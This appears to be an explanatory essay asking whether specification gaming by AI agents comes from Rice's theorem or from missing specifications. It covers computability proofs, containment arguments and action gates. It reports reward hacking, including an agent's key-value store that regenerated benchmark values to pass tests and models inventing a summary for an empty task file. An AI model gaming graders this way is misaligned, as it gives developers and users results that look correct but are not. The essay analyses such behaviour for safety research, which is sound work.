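# Why subverting a task's intent is not a formal semantic property of programs

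## Two explanations of why exploits in agent tasks cannot all be ruled out

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that works towards a goal by running commands, editing files and using the results to choose its next step. Developers train and test agents on tasks that a computer can score. Agents sometimes earn a high score by means that the people who set the task did not want, which researchers call reward hacking or specification gaming. Developers can usually block any one trick once they have seen it, but nobody has managed to block all of them in advance. One explanation draws on computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies what step-by-step procedures can and cannot do. A quite different explanation starts from the everyday difficulty of writing down everything one wants.

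### A store that did not keep its values

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a running example that both accounts seem to fit. A key-value store is a simple database in which a client saves a value under a key and later uses the key to retrieve it. Developers asked an AI optimizer for a faster store, and it produced one that handled about six times as many operations per second. The new store passed every correctness test but kept almost none of the data that clients supplied. The benchmark's values were predictable, so the program saved a short seed for each one and regenerated the value whenever a client asked for it.

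Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) report the incident first-hand in *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*. In their pipeline, Jitskit, coding agents write a whole store from scratch, and test results and speed measurements guide the next round. The benchmark was YCSB, a standard database workload, in which a fixed rule computes each value from the key and a small seed. After about twelve rounds without progress, throughput jumped. A human reviewer, surprised by the gain, read the code and found a pseudo-random number generator in the part that answers read requests. The program stored 16 bytes per key and recomputed the rest, and it passed the tests because every byte it returned was correct.

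An example task that Liu and colleagues print has 250 million keys, 100-byte values and a memory budget of 8 gigabytes. The values total 25 gigabytes, so a store that keeps them in full has to put most of them on disk, which is slow. With the trick, the store needs only 16 bytes per key, or 4 gigabytes in total, so everything fits in memory. The problem appears only after deployment. If a shop put its customers' orders into such a store, it would get back bytes it had never supplied.

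### Tasks, graders, intent and exploits

An agent task consists of an instruction, a computing environment to act in, and a grader, the procedure that accepts or scores the agent's work. Here the instruction was to build a fast store, and the grader combined correctness tests with a speed measurement. Graders can check different things. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes an agent's closing message from the outcome. An agent may announce that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

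The intent is what the people who set the task want done, whether or not they wrote it down. A specification states explicitly what counts as acceptable, and it is formal when exact rules settle every case it covers. Jitskit's specification consists of three "cards", for the requirements, the environment and the expected workload. According to Krentsel and colleagues, intent has "no authoritative recorded form", and anything written down belongs to the requirements, which only approximate the intent.

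An exploit is a way of satisfying the grader that goes against the intent. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, use a similar test, which asks whether the action scores highly and whether developers or users did not intend it. In one of their eight settings, a model has to complete a batch of written tasks, but the file for one task is empty. The grader checks only that every task has an answer in the right format. Some models invented a summary of an article that was not there. Every frontier model in the study exploited its task at least sometimes in most of the settings.

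A surprising solution need not be an exploit. Anthropic's engineers describe a flight-booking test in which their model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed the test as written, yet it had found a better solution for the user. One also cannot always tell from the program alone whether a solution is an exploit. Another Jitskit store used each key directly as a position in an array, without a hash function, which is the usual way to spread keys over memory. That worked only because the keys in the test data were closely packed whole numbers. Liu and colleagues count this as a hack, but they add that if the real deployment will have such keys, the designers should write that into the workload card. The same shortcut then becomes legitimate specialization, without any change to the code.

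### Algorithms and undecidable questions

An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that a machine can carry out step by step, without judgement. Long division is an algorithm, and so is an automated test suite. Algorithms are most useful for answering whole classes of questions, such as "Is this number prime?", which is a separate question for each number. An algorithm decides a class if it always stops and gives the right yes or no answer.

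The halting problem is to determine, for any given program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Running the program settles the question only if it stops, because a program that is still running after a year might stop later or never stop.

No algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the usual short proof. Suppose there were a halting tester that was always right. Someone could then write a program *q* that takes the text of any program *p* and uses the tester to check whether *p* would stop with its own text as input. If the result is that *p* stops, *q* goes into an endless loop; otherwise, *q* stops at once. When *q* runs on its own text, it does the opposite of what the tester predicts, so the tester is wrong. Textbooks usually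 credit Alan Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu find neither the problem nor this proof in it. The argument is in a 1952 book by Stephen Kleene, and the name "halting problem" is in a 1958 book by Martin Davis. They still think a qualified credit to Turing is fair, because he proved that no algorithm can solve a closely equivalent problem.

A class of yes-or-no questions is undecidable when no single algorithm answers all of them correctly. The term applies to the class as a whole. For example, whether a program stops on a given input is undecidable in general, but each case has a right answer, and programmers often prove what it is. The question becomes decidable with a time limit, because running a program for a million steps shows whether it stops within a million steps.

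### The undecidability explanation

An automated grader is an algorithm, and the agent's work is often a program. If no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary program halts, perhaps none can recognize every program that contains an exploit. This argument usually relies on Rice's theorem, which extends the halting result to every non-trivial semantic property of programs, roughly any property of what programs compute that some have and others lack.

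In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply the theorem to AI models in general. They argue that it is undecidable whether an arbitrary model meets a given non-trivial standard for its outputs. They propose constructing systems that come with a proof of alignment from the start, instead of testing arbitrary finished models.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) give the clearest recent version in *The Self-Improvement Problem*. They consider agents that propose changes to themselves, and an automated gate, such as a test suite or a reward model, that must accept or reject each change. They prove that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. Designing a better target for the gate does not help, because the result holds even when the target is exactly right. The proof assumes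 that a right target exists, in the form of a "true score", a mathematical function that fixes how good each program is.

Moser and colleagues attribute the problem to unlimited computation and an unlimited range of programs, so they recommend limiting both, with timeouts, a finite number of proposals and restricted languages for updates. They also recommend sandboxing and occasional human checks, and point out that their theorems don't cover gates that consult a person. Their results concern the worst case and don't rule out useful gates in restricted settings.

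### The missing-specification explanation

Krentsel and colleagues attribute the key-value store exploit to an unwritten requirement, without appealing to computability. The agent was working to a written target, and nobody had specified in it that a store must keep arbitrary values. The researchers remark that few people would think to state this, and "certainly we didn't!" A human engineer would have taken the requirement for granted and rejected the regenerating store whatever its benchmark score.

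They give reasons to expect such omissions in any open-ended task. People can often judge a concrete behaviour more easily than they can state the rule behind it. They also learn what they want from seeing results. For example, someone may realize that large refunds need human approval only after an agent has processed one. And nobody can consider and record a verdict on every situation that a deployed program will meet.

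Liu and colleagues met the same problem in a case that didn't involve an exploit. They specified a memory budget of 8 gigabytes, and the first workable store used all 8 while idle, then ran out of memory within 30 seconds of the evaluation. This was not an exploit, because the store failed. The specification didn't mention headroom, because its author assumed that any reasonable design would leave some. Adding the requirement remedied this, and the same agent then left about 15 per cent of the memory free.

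The pattern also appears outside databases. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 anecdotes from across machine learning and traces many of the unwelcome surprises among them to an incomplete reward or an unstated constraint. The anecdotes show that this cause turns up in many fields, but they cannot show how common it is.

On this account, the remedy is to specify more requirements and test for them. For the store, Krentsel and colleagues would add a requirement to preserve whatever clients supply, and would fill the benchmark with unpredictable values. Liu and colleagues put a random tag into the values on each run, and forbid the code that handles reads from calling a random number generator. For a narrow enough task, the requirements and tests can be complete. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a circuit that only has to add two 8-bit numbers correctly modulo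 256. There are 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, so one can write down the right answer for each and check them all. Speed or power consumption would need separate requirements.

### Why the remedies differ

The remedies that follow from the two explanations cannot replace each other. Jitskit's benchmark runs last 30 seconds, and in the main experiments the agents get 50 rounds per specification. These are exactly the kind of limits that the undecidability explanation calls for, but a store that regenerates its values meets them as easily as one that keeps them. A tighter timeout would favour the regenerating store, which is faster. Moser and colleagues concede more generally that once designers have bounded everything, the remaining risk is the gap between what the grader measures and what they intended.

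Conversely, a complete specification does not guarantee a perfect grader. The gate in Moser and colleagues' proof has a fully defined target but still fails on at least some programs. A developer who mistakes a sentence missing from the specification for undecidability will spend effort on limits and proofs instead of adding the sentence. If the problem is a computational limit and the developer blames the specification, they will keep adding rules that no grader can fully enforce.

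### The thesis in two parts

The thesis tested here is that missing specifications are the better explanation. The logical claim is that Rice's theorem applies only to precisely defined properties of programs, and "subverts the intent" is not one. If so, the theorem cannot show that detecting subversion is undecidable, because no one has yet defined the questions an algorithm would have to answer. The causal claim is that when an exploit is hard to close, the cause is usually a missing specification.

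The logical part and the causal part could each hold without the other, because the first is tested against the wording of a theorem and its proof, and the second against records of what agents did. Even if "subverts the intent" is too vague for the theorem, most of the stubborn exploits might still break clearly written rules, and get through because the grader enforced them badly or the agent ignored them. There is a hint of this in the experiments of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, where explicitly telling models not to exploit particular features of the environment lowered the rate of exploits considerably but not to zero. Conversely, if a philosopher found an exact definition of subversion that met all the theorem's conditions, the logical part would be false, but engineers might still find that nearly every exploit in their logs came from a sentence missing from the task description.

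Even the key-value store is less clear evidence for the causal part than it looks. On the example requirement card that Liu and colleagues print, a read must return the "last Upsert", the value most recently written. A store that regenerates benchmark values breaks that rule as soon as a client writes anything else. The card is only an example and the incident happened early in the project, so the agent may have had less detailed requirements. But Liu and colleagues group the trick with hacks that exploit a regularity in the test data, separately from those that violate "an invariant no one wrote down". Krentsel and colleagues, who include several of the same people, later blamed both the requirements and the test data. If the rule was on the agent's card, the fault lay with a benchmark whose values anyone could recompute, and the case counts against the causal part.

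## What Rice's theorem says and what its proof uses

Rice's theorem covers "subverts the intent" only if that property meets the theorem's conditions, which concern the function a program computes, not the program itself.

### Programs and the functions they compute

Computability theorists usually consider programs that take a whole number (0, 1, 2 and so on) as input and return a whole number. Such programs can also work on text and files, because a computer stores any text or file as a string of digits that can be read as a number. This includes a program's own text, so one program can take another as its input.

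A program may return a value for some inputs and run forever on others, in which case the function it computes is undefined on those others. A function that may be undefined on some inputs is called partial, and a partial computable function is a partial function that some program computes. Squaring is one, although it is defined on every input. The empty function, which is defined on no inputs, is another, and a program computes it by looping forever on every input.

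Different programs can compute the same function. One program might find the square of *n* by multiplying *n* by itself, and another by adding up the first *n* odd numbers (for example, 3² = 1 + 3 + 5 = 9). Every partial computable function has infinitely many programs, because one can always pad a program with steps that add a number and then subtract it again (the example is from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions*).

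A property of programs is semantic if any two programs that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it. "Returns 9 on input 3" is semantic. So is "stops on every input", because the function is undefined wherever the program doesn't stop. "Contains a multiplication sign" is syntactic, meaning that it depends on how the program is written. The first squaring program has a multiplication sign and the second can be written without one, though both compute the same function. A program's index is the number that identifies it, and an index set is the set of indices of all programs with a given semantic property.

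A property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it.

### The theorem

Let *C* be any set of partial computable functions. According to Rice's theorem, an algorithm can decide whether every given program computes a member of *C* only if *C* is empty or contains every partial computable function. The algorithm can answer "no" every time in the first case and "yes" every time in the second. Each non-trivial semantic property corresponds to a set other than these two, so no algorithm decides it for all programs.

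Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, worked with sets of numbers instead of functions, taking each program to describe the set of values it returns over all its inputs. He first showed that if a program can list all the programs whose sets have some non-trivial property, then the set of all whole numbers must have that property. If an algorithm could decide the property, one could list both the programs whose sets have it and those whose sets lack it. The set of all whole numbers would then have to both have the property and lack it, which is impossible. Later authors mostly use one of two other proofs.

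### A proof from the halting problem

In the first of these, a checker for a non-trivial semantic property would give us a halting tester, which cannot exist. Take the property "computes the square", and suppose that a checker called `computes_square` always stops and gives the right answer about any program. The following procedure would then determine whether any program *a* stops on any input *i*:

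```
halts(a, i):
    write a program t, where t(n) is:
        run a on input i and ignore the result
        return n * n
    return computes_square(t)
```

The procedure writes out the text of *t* and hands it to the checker, but never runs it. There are two cases:

- If *a* stops on *i*, then *t* gets past its first line whatever *n* is, and returns the square of *n*. So *t* computes the square, and the checker answers "yes".
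- If *a* runs forever on *i*, then *t* never reaches its second line and returns nothing for any *n*. So *t* computes the empty function, and the checker answers "no".

Either way, the answer about *t* is also the right answer to whether *a* stops on *i*. No algorithm can answer that question for every *a* and *i*, so the checker cannot exist.

The argument works only if the property is semantic. If *a* stops, *t* may take a billion steps before it squares anything, and its text may look nothing like an ordinary squaring program. The right answer for both programs is still "yes" because they compute the same function.

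The proof doesn't depend on squaring. For most other properties, we can replace the last line of *t* with any program that has the property. This doesn't work if the empty function also has the property. For example, a program that never returns anything has the property "never returns 7". In that case, *t* should end with a program that lacks the property, such as one that always returns 7. Then *t* lacks the property exactly when *a* stops on *i*, so the procedure has to reverse the checker's answer.

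Logicians call this method a reduction. It turns each question in one class into a question in another, so an algorithm for the second class would also provide one for the first.

### Kleene's recursion theorem and a shorter proof

The other proof uses the recursion theorem, which Stephen Kleene proved in 1938, instead of the halting problem. The theorem is that for every program *f* with two inputs, there is a program *e* with one input such that, for every *x*, running *e* on *x* has the same result as running *f* on the pair (*e*, *x*). *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (Kavvos, 2017) summarizes this as "We can always write a program in terms of its own source." For example, if *f* returns its first input, then *e* is a program that prints itself.

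This looks circular, as if the text of *e* had to contain a complete copy of itself. The proof avoids the circle with a mechanical procedure *S* that fills in one input of a program in advance. Given a two-input program *p* and a value *v*, *S*(*p*, *v*) is the text of a one-input program that does on *x* whatever *p* does on (*v*, *x*). That such a procedure exists is known as the s-m-n theorem. Now let *p* be the program that, on inputs *v* and *x*, first works out *S*(*v*, *v*) and then runs *f* on the pair (*S*(*v*, *v*), *x*). Let *e* be *S*(*p*, *p*). Then:

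1. Running *e* on *x* amounts to running *p* on (*p*, *x*), because *e* is *p* with *p* filled in as the first input.
2. The program *p* starts by working out *S*(*p*, *p*), which is *e*.
3. It then runs *f* on (*e*, *x*), as the theorem requires.

Rice's theorem follows in a few lines. Suppose that there is a checker for some non-trivial semantic property. Choose a program that has the property and one that lacks it, and let *f* be:

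```
f(e, x):
    if checker(e) = yes:
        run no_program on x
    else:
        run yes_program on x
```

The recursion theorem gives a program *e* that does on every *x* what *f* does on (*e*, *x*). If the checker outputs "yes" for *e*, then *e* computes the same function as the program that lacks the property. Because the property is semantic, *e* lacks it too, and the checker is wrong. If the checker outputs "no", then *e* computes the same function as the program that has the property, and the checker is wrong again. The program *q* in the usual halting proof makes a halting tester wrong in the same way, and the argument here applies to a checker for any non-trivial semantic property.

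Carneiro (2018), in *Formalizing computability theory via partial recursive functions*, proved the theorem this way in Lean, which checks every step by computer. He then used it to prove that the halting problem is undecidable. "Stops on input 0" is a semantic property. A program that always returns 0 has it, and a program that loops forever lacks it, so by the theorem no algorithm can decide it.

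### What the proofs need

The recursion proof makes some demands on the programming language. Kavvos (2016), in *On the Semantics of Intensionality*, lists three: a program must be able to run either of two given programs, choose between them depending on its input, and refer to its own text. Any general-purpose language allows all of these. The other requirements concern the property and the checker's task:

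- There is a "yes" program, which has the property.
- There is a "no" program, which lacks it.
- The property is invariant under equal behaviour, so that programs computing the same function get the same verdict.
- One may give the checker any program at all, including one built to defeat it.

In *Parametric Church's Thesis*, Forster (2021) states the first three as explicit assumptions of the theorem. The fourth is part of the setting, because the property has to be defined for every whole number, and every whole number is the code of some program.

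A recent proof with a different starting point has the same requirements. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (Brossard, 2026) starts from Hilbert's tenth problem and uses neither the halting problem nor self-reference. Hilbert's tenth problem asks for an algorithm to tell whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such algorithm exists.

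For each equation, Brossard constructs two programs that search for a solution. If the search succeeds, the first goes on to behave like a "yes" program and the second like a "no" program, so a correct checker would give them different verdicts. If the equation has no solution, both programs search forever. They then compute the same function, so the checker must give them the same verdict. Comparing the two verdicts would therefore determine whether any given equation has a solution, which is impossible.

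When one of the four requirements is missing, the question may become easy. No program solves the halting problem, so a checker for the property "solves the halting problem" can always answer "no". A checker that only has to handle ten known programs can store the ten answers.

Restricting which programs the checker must handle does not always help, however. Rice showed that his result still holds if every program given to the checker stops on every input. It holds even for the primitive recursive functions, which programs can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. Each run of such a program ends, but the program has infinitely many possible inputs, and a property of the set of all its outputs may depend on what it returns for any one of them.

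### Properties that are not semantic

Hemaspaandra and Rothe's *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* gives "runs for at least seven steps on input 1776" as an example of a property that the theorem does not cover. The property is decidable because it concerns only a fixed number of steps, and it is not semantic because two programs that compute the same function can differ in it. One squaring program may finish in three steps while another first counts to a hundred. The speed requirement on the key-value store was not semantic either, because two stores can return the same bytes for every request and still differ in how many requests they handle per second.

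A property that is not semantic can still be undecidable. One example is "contains a multiplication sign and stops on every input". It is not semantic, because programs with and without the sign can compute the same function. But adding a useless multiplication to a program doesn't change what it computes, so we could use a checker for this property to decide which programs stop on every input, which is undecidable by Rice's theorem. Showing that a property is not semantic therefore means that the theorem doesn't apply to it directly, not that the property is decidable.

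People applying the theorem also have to decide what counts as a program's behaviour. Hemaspaandra and Rothe define it as the set of inputs that the program accepts, so they place a second property, "fails to stop on some input", outside the theorem as well. Two programs can accept the same inputs even if one rejects an input by stopping with a "no" and the other rejects it by never stopping. If behaviour means the partial function that the program computes, as it does here, those two programs behave differently and the property is semantic. Kavvos's thesis describes a range of such standards. Two programs may count as the same if they return the same results, or only if they also use similar resources, or only if their texts match. Rice's theorem applies only to properties that don't distinguish between programs with the same results.

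### Checkers that are sometimes wrong or silent

The theorem rules out a checker that always stops and is right about every program. Useful checkers give up part of this. A sound checker never accepts a program that lacks the desired property, but it may be incomplete, meaning it rejects some programs that have the property.

Type systems in programming languages are a familiar example. A type checker reads a program before it runs and rejects it if, say, a line adds a number to a word. A typical type checker rejects the program even if that line is set to run only when 2 + 2 = 5, and so never runs. The programmer then has to rewrite a harmless program, but in return gets a guarantee that no accepted program will make this kind of error.

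A finite set of tests usually errs in the other direction, by accepting some programs that would fail on an input nobody tried.

Other procedures are never wrong but sometimes give no answer. Rice's paper shows how to list every program that returns a given number, such as 7, for at least one input. The procedure runs all programs on all inputs, a few steps at a time, and lists each program as soon as it returns 7. Every such program eventually appears on the list, but a program's absence so far is never enough alone to conclude that it won't appear later.

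Designers can also ask for a proof with each program, much as Melo and colleagues propose for AI models. Checking a formal proof is mechanical, even when finding one takes ingenuity.

### Particular programs

Rice himself remarked on the difference between a general method and a single case: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

A semantic property that no algorithm can decide for all programs can still be proved for a particular program, such as the squaring program that adds odd numbers. Its running total starts at 0. It adds 1, then 3, then 5, and so on, and stops after *n* additions. The proof shows that the total after *k* additions is *k*². This is true at the start, when both are 0. If it is true after *k* additions, the program next adds 2*k* + 1, and *k*² + 2*k* + 1 equals (*k* + 1)², so it is also true after *k* + 1 additions. The total after *n*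 additions is therefore *n*², which proves the program correct for infinitely many inputs. This is consistent with Rice's theorem because the proof relies on features of this program and would not help with most others.

### Why a single question cannot be undecidable

Poonen (2012) points out in *Undecidable problems* that for any single yes-or-no question, some algorithm outputs the right answer, even if nobody knows which algorithm it is. For example, a program could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. The program either stops or doesn't, so one of two algorithms, "print yes" and "print no", correctly answers whether it stops.

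A class is decidable if a correct algorithm for it exists, even if nobody can identify that algorithm. It therefore doesn't matter that neither algorithm does anything to find out the answer. The physics paper *Projected Entangled Pair States* (2018) explains that the same reasoning covers any finite list of questions. Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible combinations of answers, and an algorithm that prints the right combination decides all three. Only an infinite class can be undecidable, because no finite table can hold all its answers.

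This also holds for the program *e* in the recursion proof. Every checker gets some program wrong, and Kavvos's thesis notes that one can compute a suitable *e* from the text of *f*. Another checker can have the right answer for that *e* built in, but it will fail on some other program. So the question "Does this program compute the square?" is undecidable only when "this program" can be any program, not when it is the one program that an agent has just submitted.

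That one question may still be very hard, and there may be no proof of the answer. Logicians also call a single statement undecidable when a given system of axioms can neither prove nor refute it. Poonen distinguishes this meaning from the one that applies to classes of questions, but the two are connected. Suppose a sound system of axioms could settle, for every program and input, whether the program stops. An algorithm could then solve the halting problem by listing the system's theorems until the answer appeared. So for any sound system whose theorems an algorithm can list, there is a program that never stops on some input, though the system cannot prove this. Poonen shows that there are infinitely many such cases. A stronger system of axioms may settle some of them, but it will leave others open.

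## How undecidability arguments about AI obtain a definite property

Rice's theorem applies to a property only if each program definitely has it or definitely lacks it. "Computes the square" meets that condition because mathematicians have defined squaring. "Harmful", "aligned" and "safe" have no such definition, so anyone who wants to prove that no algorithm can detect harmful programs must first replace "harmful" with a precisely defined property. Readers can usually find the sentence in a published argument that makes this substitution.

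### An operation that harms by assumption

The best-known argument concerns superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) assume what they call a best case, in which people can already write "a perfectly reliable set of control strategies" in a precise programming language, and ask whether containment would then succeed. Their journal version (2021), which has the same title, keeps this assumption and the proof.

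A controller is supposed to block a program *R* on an input *D* if running it would harm humans, and to allow it otherwise. For this it needs a checker, `Harm(R, D)`, that always stops and returns true or false. To show that no such checker exists, Alfonseca and colleagues construct this program:

```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on input I
    HarmHumans()
```

"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" defines a program, `HaltHarm`, that runs a Turing machine *T* on an input *I* and then runs `HarmHumans()`. The paper stipulates that `HarmHumans()` is an explicit program that harms humans and finishes in a finite time, and that *T* runs in isolation from the outside world, so running it harms nobody. `HaltHarm` therefore harms people exactly when *T* halts on *I*, and a correct harm checker would solve the halting problem.

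This is the reduction that proves Rice's theorem, with `HarmHumans()` in place of squaring. It shows that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever run one particular operation. The proof doesn't depend on what the operation does, so its connection with harm comes entirely from the stipulation. If `HarmHumans()` printed "hello" instead, the same proof would show that no algorithm can always tell whether a program will print "hello".

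The reduction needs only part of the best-case assumption. It relies on two verdicts, that `HarmHumans()` is harmful and that an isolated computation is not, and it involves no borderline cases. Someone who agrees with both verdicts could accept the proof without a complete definition of harm. But the proof does not help decide cases in which people disagree about what counts as harm or have never considered the matter.

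Alfonseca and colleagues know that such cases exist. Before the proof, they retell an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI told to maximize happiness destroys all life and runs fast simulations of happy thoughts instead. The best-case assumption then excludes failures of this kind from the theorem.

They also cite Rice's theorem directly, but describe it too broadly. They say it shows that any non-trivial property of a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) is undecidable, and give "harm humans" and "display superintelligence" as examples. They leave out the condition that the property must be semantic. Fox (2024) disputes their use of the theorem on other grounds.

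### Particular programs and programs that run others

In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), researchers at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk accept the reduction but deny that it makes AI safety impossible. They point out that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about particular ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers have also formally verified an operating system, and they can write code in ways that make verification easier.

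Alfonseca and colleagues had already answered this objection in their article, published a month earlier. They say formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those in train scheduling. A superintelligence would be written in a general-purpose language, have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. They assume that it could simulate any program and that its language would include `HarmHumans()`. In their view, a system restricted enough to verify could not help with problems like epidemics, poverty and climate change.

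A question about a single fixed program can still be undecidable if it must be answered for every input. An interpreter, for example, runs whatever program it receives. If those programs may call `HarmHumans()`, no algorithm can tell for every input whether the interpreter will harm someone.

CSER replies that nobody has to build an AI that runs arbitrary subprograms. The problems people care about are not arbitrary, and a sensible system would choose routines that are likely to finish and to help. CSER also discusses Turing's remark, quoted by Alfonseca and colleagues, that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. People could carry out any program by hand, but hardly anyone would call them unpredictable in principle for that reason.

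This is doubtful as a description of present-day coding agents, which routinely write and run new programs. Jitskit's agents, for example, wrote entire databases. A better reply is that running arbitrary programs does not by itself make harm undecidable. An interpreter that gives its programs no access to `HarmHumans()` can run any program, and one short proof shows that none of them will ever call that function. The original reduction relies on the same fact when it treats *T* as harmless because *T* is isolated.

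Outside the proof, however, no instruction is labelled `HarmHumans()`. Alfonseca and colleagues mention that an AI that only answers questions might manipulate the people who talk to it. Designers who want to withhold the harmful operations would first have to say which outputs are harmful, which is a matter of specification. The exchange doesn't address this problem. CSER's sketch of the proof contains a function called `unsafe_function()` and concerns whether a program will ever execute "a known unsafe function".

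The two sides are closer on what the theorem means in practice than the article's title suggests. Alfonseca and colleagues allow for approximate checkers whose error rate could be arbitrarily small but not zero. They also observe that people use smartphones every day without proof that an app won't set off a nuclear war. CSER warns that complex programs can have unintended consequences that nobody can foresee in practice, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

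### A judge that returns true or false

Researchers often divide alignment into outer alignment, the problem of defining an objective that captures what people want, and inner alignment, the problem of whether a model pursues the objective it was given. Melo and colleagues' theorem covers only inner alignment. They explicitly assume that someone has already expressed the objective as a computable judge function *J*(*i*, *o*), which takes a model's input and output and returns true if the output is acceptable. A model counts as aligned if the judge returns true for the model's output on every input.

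Rice's theorem applies to alignment in this sense because the property is semantic and non-trivial. It is semantic because the judge evaluates only inputs and outputs. It is non-trivial because Melo and colleagues require every input to have at least one acceptable output and at least one input to have an unacceptable one.

For the key-value store, a judge could take a list of requests as *i* and the store's replies as *o*, and check in a few lines of code that each read returned the value most recently written under that key. It is undecidable whether an arbitrary program would pass this check on every possible list of requests. But the judge exists only because someone has written down the rule about reads.

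The published version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025), calls avoiding harmful output a semantic property and adds in brackets, "assuming we can formalize harmful or misaligned outputs in the specification". Both versions stress that the result is about arbitrary models, and both describe a simple way round it. The combined system runs the model, applies the judge to its output, and, if the judge rejects that output, substitutes a stock output that the judge accepts. As long as the model always stops, this system is aligned by construction, whatever the model is like inside. The substitutions may make the system less useful, but Melo and colleagues say the main practical difficulty is defining the judge.

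So in Melo and colleagues' framework, designers can avoid the part of the problem that computability theory makes impossible, and the part that remains is the specification. This holds for one output at a time. An agent runs a model in a loop, and judging single outputs doesn't cover what the whole loop does. The loop may also never end, so Melo and colleagues want a counter or a similar device to force it to stop.

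The claim that guaranteed halting makes alignment and other properties decidable goes too far. The example given is a neural network with *L*-bit inputs, which one could in principle test on all 2<sup>*L*</sup> inputs. That works because input length is limited as well as running time. If inputs can be of any length, Rice's result for programs that always halt still applies, and a property of the outputs may remain undecidable.

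### Objectives that are defined but not computable

In *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026), an alignment objective gives each system a score from 0 to 1. The objective only has to be "mathematically defined, though not necessarily computable", which is a weaker assumption than a computable judge. A system is aligned if its score is close enough to 1. In the paper's running example, a classifier receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. Its score is the share of inputs for which it outputs 1, which is 1 − θ. If the required score is 0.95, the classifier is aligned when θ is at most 0.05.

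Agarwal then uses Rice's theorem to prove that alignment is undecidable for architectures that can carry out any computation given unlimited memory. For feedforward networks, which pass data once through a fixed series of layers, Agarwal proves instead that checking alignment is NP-hard. No known method for solving an NP-hard problem is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Agarwal places deployed language models, with their fixed context windows and limited numerical precision, in the second group, so the claim about them is that verification is too slow, not that it is undecidable.

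A second theorem is about finite evidence. Classifiers with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 give the same output except on inputs between those two numbers, so a verifier that tests no input in that gap cannot distinguish the aligned one from the misaligned one. Agarwal presents this as a limit on every fast verification procedure, but the proof assumes that the verifier can only test a system on inputs. A verifier that can read θ can compare it with 0.05, so the theorem describes test suites better than code review.

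Agarwal briefly separates specification from verification, saying that honest use of formal verification requires a specification that "genuinely represents the alignment requirement". Agarwal also acknowledges that nobody has the true objective available when evaluating current systems, so evaluators have to use substitutes.

The most direct way to obtain a definite property is to stipulate one. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, defines an alignment property as a set *P* of partial computable functions, the kind of set that Rice's theorem is about. The systems are general: they can compute anything computable and rewrite themselves without restriction. *P* stays fixed while the system changes, for a good reason. If the criterion changed to match whatever the system did, every system would pass and "safe"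 would mean nothing. But this is only a reason to keep *P* fixed once one has it. The paper calls the constraints "human-specified" from its first paragraph and doesn't discuss how people would specify them.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues, in reply to Melo and colleagues, that no guarantee can cover all possible finite hardware. Exhaustive search can in principle check any single finite machine, but the logician Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary formal statement is true of every finite structure.

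The main new result is about self-modification. Let Φ be a computable operation that turns each program into its next version. For certain choices of *P* and Φ, no algorithm can tell for every program whether Φ preserves its status, meaning that the program and its next version both have *P* or both lack it. The proof treats "keeps its status under Φ" as a new semantic property and applies Rice's theorem to it.

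In the example, *P* is "stops on every input", and Φ replaces each program with one that behaves the same on input 0 and runs forever on all other inputs. No modified program has *P*, so Φ leaves a program's status unchanged exactly when the original program also lacked *P*. No algorithm can identify all such programs.

From this Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can determine whether a system known to be safe now will be safe after its next modification. The example contradicts this, because there any program known to have *P* will always lose *P* when modified. The theorem covers all programs, including those whose present status is unknown, so it doesn't establish a conclusion about only the programs already known to be safe. This stronger conclusion is true for some other choices of *P* and Φ, but it needs a separate proof.

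### A refund limit

The argument closest to everyday agent tasks concerns an agent that handles refunds for a financial firm. *Intent-Driven Computing* (McCann, 2026) gives "This agent stays within its refund limit" as an example of a property that no algorithm can decide for arbitrary programs. The property is definite because the limit is a number. It is also semantic if a program's behaviour includes the refunds it issues and not just the value it returns.

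McCann's solution is a programming language in which programs cannot act on the outside world directly. They can only submit a record of a proposed action, with its target and details. McCann calls this record an "intent", although it describes what the program proposes to do, not what anybody wants. A gate checks each record against a written policy, then allows the action, denies it or refers it to a person. Nobody has to predict whether the program will ever request too large a refund, because the gate would deny the request.

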